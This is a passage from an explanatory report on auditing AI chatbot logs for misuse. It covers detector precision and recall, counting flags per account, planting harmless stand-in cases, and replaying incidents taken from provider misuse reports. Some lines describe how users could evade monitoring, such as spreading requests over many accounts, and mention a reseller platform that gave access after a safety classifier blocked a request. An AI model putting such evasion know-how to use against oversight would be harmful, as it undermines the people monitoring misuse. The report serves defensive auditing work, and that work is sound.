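This gives (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.01%, which is correct. But if the auditor had measured the false-positive rate as 0.99% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 0.021%, more than twice the true rate. If the auditor had measured 1.01%, the estimate would be negative. When misuse is rare, it is safer to have people review the flagged conversations and count only the confirmed cases.

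### Reviewing twice and counting accounts

At a minute each, the 10,089 flagged conversations would take a person 168 hours to read. A second detector can shorten the list. Suppose it also has 90% recall, so that 81 of the 90 true cases remain. The number of false alarms left depends on whether the two detectors make the same mistakes:

| Share of the false alarms that the second detector also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
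|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 45% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |

The higher figure is more realistic if both detectors read the same text, since they will often misclassify the same conversations. The second stage is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the account's other conversations.

Counting flags by account can help even more. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and ten of these accounts produced all 100 cases of misuse, ten each. An ordinary account will average 0.2 false alarms, and only about two of the 49,990 ordinary accounts will have four or more. All ten misusers almost certainly will have at least four flags. An auditor who opens only accounts with at least four flags will open about twelve, ten of which belong to misusers. This raises precision from 0.9% to about 83% with the same detector.

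This calculation assumes that false alarms fall on accounts at random, but a crime novelist may set off the detector every day. The method also depends on repeated misuse. If 100 accounts had misused the service once each, the rule of four flags would miss nearly all of them. People who expect a provider to count flags by account can spread their requests over many accounts, so the auditor should also group accounts that share a template or other unusual wording.

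Corpus methods avoid part of the problem because they count words across the whole log before anyone judges a conversation. If all 100 cases mention quizghost, the word takes up one row in the keyword list, and a reader judges it once. Reading a list of 200 rows takes minutes, even if the other 199 are harmless. The most useful measure of recall for these methods is the share of *kinds* of misuse they find, because searching for a keyword from one conversation finds the others that contain it. This advantage disappears when each person describes the misuse in different, ordinary words.

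### What finding nothing proves

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 250,000 conversations and find no misuse. If the true share of misuse is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^250,000. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^250,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 250,000 = 12 per million

In a log of 100 million conversations, that is 1,200 cases. The sample can't rule out that many, but it isn't evidence that there are that many.

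The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise only a share r, the sample is in effect smaller, and the bound becomes 3 / (250,000 × r):

| Recall | Upper bound per million | Cases in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 90% | 13 | 1,300 |
| 50% | 24 | 2,400 |
| 10% | 120 | 12,000 |
| 0% | none | none |

The last row applies to a code that nobody on the team would recognise. If the team finds no examples of that code in a sample of any size, they still can't tell how often people use it.

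An average recall can hide the same problem. Cases of one misuse tend to share wording, so a detector may catch all of them or none. A recall of 50% could mean the detector finds every request for quizghost and no request for "lemonade". The bound of 24 per million would then be too cautious for quizghost and meaningless for "lemonade". Auditors should therefore state a separate bound for each kind of misuse they have tested.

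Ruling out rare misuse by random sampling takes very large samples. With 50% recall, an auditor would have to check 6 million conversations and find no misuse to bring the upper bound on its rate down to one per million. That bound still wouldn't cover conversations that the provider never kept or that somebody removed from the log.

### Planting harmless stand-ins

All these calculations need a figure for recall, but nobody knows how much misuse a real log contains. The auditor can get round this by adding known cases to a copy of the log. They should be harmless, so that nobody has to write dangerous material, but they should leave the same traces as real misuse. At the school, they might be:

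| Trace | Stand-in |
|---|---|
| A new name, like "quizghost" | Questions about installing "leafpilot", an invented program that identifies plants |
| An old word with a new meaning, like "lemonade" | "small umbrella about Rome, four lines", to which the reply is a poem |
| An unusual request in ordinary words | Requests for a speech at a pet's funeral, each worded differently |

The test then has four steps:

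1. Somebody outside the audit team writes the stand-ins, with realistic replies, times and typing errors, and checks that nothing similar is already in the log.
2. This person inserts versions of each at several frequencies, such as 5, 50 and 500 accounts, and leaves some weeks without any.
3. The analysts carry out their normal audit without knowing what to look for or which weeks contain stand-ins. A separate team uses each method, so that one method's results don't help another.
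4. Each team records every lead, the day it appeared and the time spent reading. The person who planted the stand-ins then compares the leads with the list.

For a log of a million conversations, the results might look like this:

| Stand-in | Method | 5 accounts | 50 accounts | 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leafpilot | Word counts and concordances | Day 2 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Leafpilot | Summarise-and-cluster system | Missed | Missed | Day 6 |
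| Umbrella | Word counts and concordances | Missed | Day 9 | Day 3 |
| Umbrella | Summarise-and-cluster system | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Pet's funeral | Word counts and concordances | Missed | Missed | Day 8 |
| Pet's funeral | Summarise-and-cluster system | Missed | Day 6 | Day 3 |

In this invented result, word counts found six of the nine stand-ins and the summarise-and-cluster system found three. If the word counts took 18 hours of reading and the system took three, each find took three hours with word counts and one hour with the system. Word counts found two of the system's three stand-ins later or not at all, so the school would have good reason to use both methods.

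The auditor should also find out why a method missed something. If the summarise-and-cluster system reads a random tenth of the log, and five accounts each mention leafpilot in one conversation, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five is in the sample. A larger sample would make this kind of miss less likely, but a better question for the model would not.

One test with nine stand-ins is too small to measure recall precisely. Even if a method found 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 68% to 99%. The school would need to repeat the test with new stand-ins, which would also show whether the analysts had only learned to recognise the old ones.

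The main weakness of planted cases is that they contain only tricks the person planting them could think of. The school could get more realistic cases by setting up a test chatbot that refuses to write limericks and asking volunteers to get one from it anyway. The volunteers would invent their own codes, some would first try the plain word, and the log would record real refusals. Adding these conversations to the copy of the log would test whether the analysts can find codes that neither they nor the organiser invented.

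### Agreement between readers

Recall and precision also depend on the people who decide what counts as misuse. Suppose two readers independently judge 1,000 flagged conversations:

| | Reader B: misuse | Reader B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: misuse | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A: harmless | 5 | 985 |

They agree on 99% of the conversations, which sounds excellent. But each found ten cases of misuse, and only five of these were the same. Cohen's kappa is 0.49, which is only moderate. A simpler measure for rare cases is positive agreement, which divides twice the number of shared cases by the total number of cases the two readers found:

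2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 0.50

The detector's precision is 0.5% if misuse means what both readers flagged, and 1.5% if it means what either flagged. An auditor should report both figures, and rewrite the definitions if the figures are far apart.

Some disagreements concern borderline cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* notes that when experts review a language model's false positives, they usually find content close to the policy's limit and seldom anything plainly harmless. A third category for borderline cases would preserve this information.

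The organiser can check whether the readers miss cases by adding some of the stand-ins to their pile, along with a written rule that makes them reportable. Showing each reader a few of the same conversations again a week later would show whether they make the same decisions.

### Replaying past incidents

An auditor can test the methods on real misuse by replaying a past incident. The auditor takes a case that the provider has confirmed and runs the methods on the log as it stood in the weeks before anyone knew about the misuse. This shows when each method would have produced a lead, and the auditor can compare that date with the date the provider learned of the misuse.

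Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suitable case. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. A program asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 prompts for image generators. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. That averages three or four batches per account, so no single account may have stood out. A list of frequent word sequences, with the number of accounts that used each, might have shown that many accounts sent the same instructions. A replay could show on which day those instructions would have reached the top of the list, and how many harmless templates a reader would have had to check first.

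The auditor must keep knowledge gained after the incident out of the replay. The reference corpus, word lists and embeddings should all date from before the incident. So should any language model, because a later one may have been trained on text containing a name that was new at the time. The analysts should not know which incident they are replaying.

The old log may no longer exist in full. If the provider has kept the flagged conversations but deleted the ordinary ones, the misuse will look far more common than it was, and any method will seem to find it easily. If the provider saved a weekly list of words and short word sequences, with the number of accounts that used each, analysts could run many replays without the full text. The lists would need the same privacy safeguards as the analysts' list of new words.

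A replay measures how early a method would have found misuse that the provider eventually discovered. It can't show whether the method would find misuse that everybody missed, so an audit also needs planted cases.

### What the published evidence supports

Few published studies appear to test whether keyness, collocation or semantic change can be used to find misuse in prompt logs. The study by Šekrst and Karlić comes close, but it describes how people phrase prompts and doesn't test whether corpus methods detect misuse.

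The evidence for corpus methods is therefore indirect. Methods based on context have found drug slang on social media, although they missed most political dog whistles. Anthropic's Clio has found coordinated accounts in a real log, but it groups summaries written by a language model rather than the original text.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports a more encouraging result. Only one of the detectors it compared kept its precision above 50% when 2% of the records were attacks. That detector used TF-IDF, which is similar to keyness and gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the rest of the collection. However, the records came from AI agents, and a word-based detector may do well in such a test simply because the attacks share phrases.

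Dubois and colleagues recommend exploring the logs of AI systems with simple counts, such as the number of messages per conversation, and with searches for phrases such as "I cannot help with". This is useful practical advice, but they give no figure for recall.

### First signals in providers' misuse reports

Providers' misuse reports could show whether wording exposes misuse in practice, but they seldom include much about how a case began. Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most informative because it states how the company found each of nine influence operations. Two cases began with outside tips, one from the research project All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI. Anthropic attributes two others to "internal detections" and five to its own investigations, but neither description shows whether the first clue was a phrase, an account's behaviour or something else.

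In another case, the first signal was in the text of a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. A biological safety classifier blocked the request. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

To find accounts that copy Claude's abilities into other models, Anthropic looks for irregular activity and metadata that point to networks of resold access. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic says only that it found them through automated safeguards and investigations.

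OpenAI discloses less. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven cases but names the first lead in only one, a tip from Meta. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces a case to an investigation into AI-generated social media posts but doesn't explain what drew attention to them. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), the accounts' activity overlapped with public reports on known hacking groups, and at least one account was registered with an email address reportedly also used for phishing. The overlap helped identify the users but may not have been the first clue.

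Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, Google's own research and the work that Mandiant, its security firm, does for hacked organisations. A finding in such a report may therefore have come from a victim's computer rather than a prompt log.

The reports describe many traces that an auditor could look for. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) used wording as evidence of who was behind a group of accounts. The accounts' prompts repeatedly contained terms typical of China's public security system, and one user called its social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

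| Operation | Trace in the log | Method that might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Fixed batches requested from 29 accounts | Word sequences counted by account |
| Political posts in Kenya | Requests for exactly 50 tweets at a time | Repeated word sequences |
| Romance scam run from Cambodia | A "kill" value in rupiah for each victim | Collocation |
| Chinese posts about technology and tariffs | Public security terms and "water army" | Keyness |
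| Dating apps with hidden AI personas | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks | Account and time fields |

The person in the Kenyan case also used the same template to advertise shops. An auditor who read only those prompts might have dismissed the template as marketing and missed the misuse.

Analyzing wording would probably have done little to expose the dating apps. The operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. Similarly, a Russian buyer of goods with military uses sent requests for quotes and supplier searches that each seemed mundane. Only the combination revealed the buyer's purpose, so a test using single conversations would not measure whether an audit can find this kind of misuse.

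The published cases can't show how often each kind of signal is the first to reveal misuse. They include only misuse that somebody caught, and Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. If a provider relies on outside tips to find influence operations, its reports will mostly contain operations that outsiders can see. Providers also have a reason to withhold their best signals, because misusers could learn to avoid them.

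A provider could learn more from tips by checking whether its own methods had already flagged the accounts. Suppose 20 tips turn out to be correct, and the provider had already flagged the accounts in five of them. Its estimated recall for such cases is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 49%. The estimate would apply only to misuse with visible results, such as fake news sites, because outsiders are unlikely to report misuse that leaves no trace beyond the conversation.
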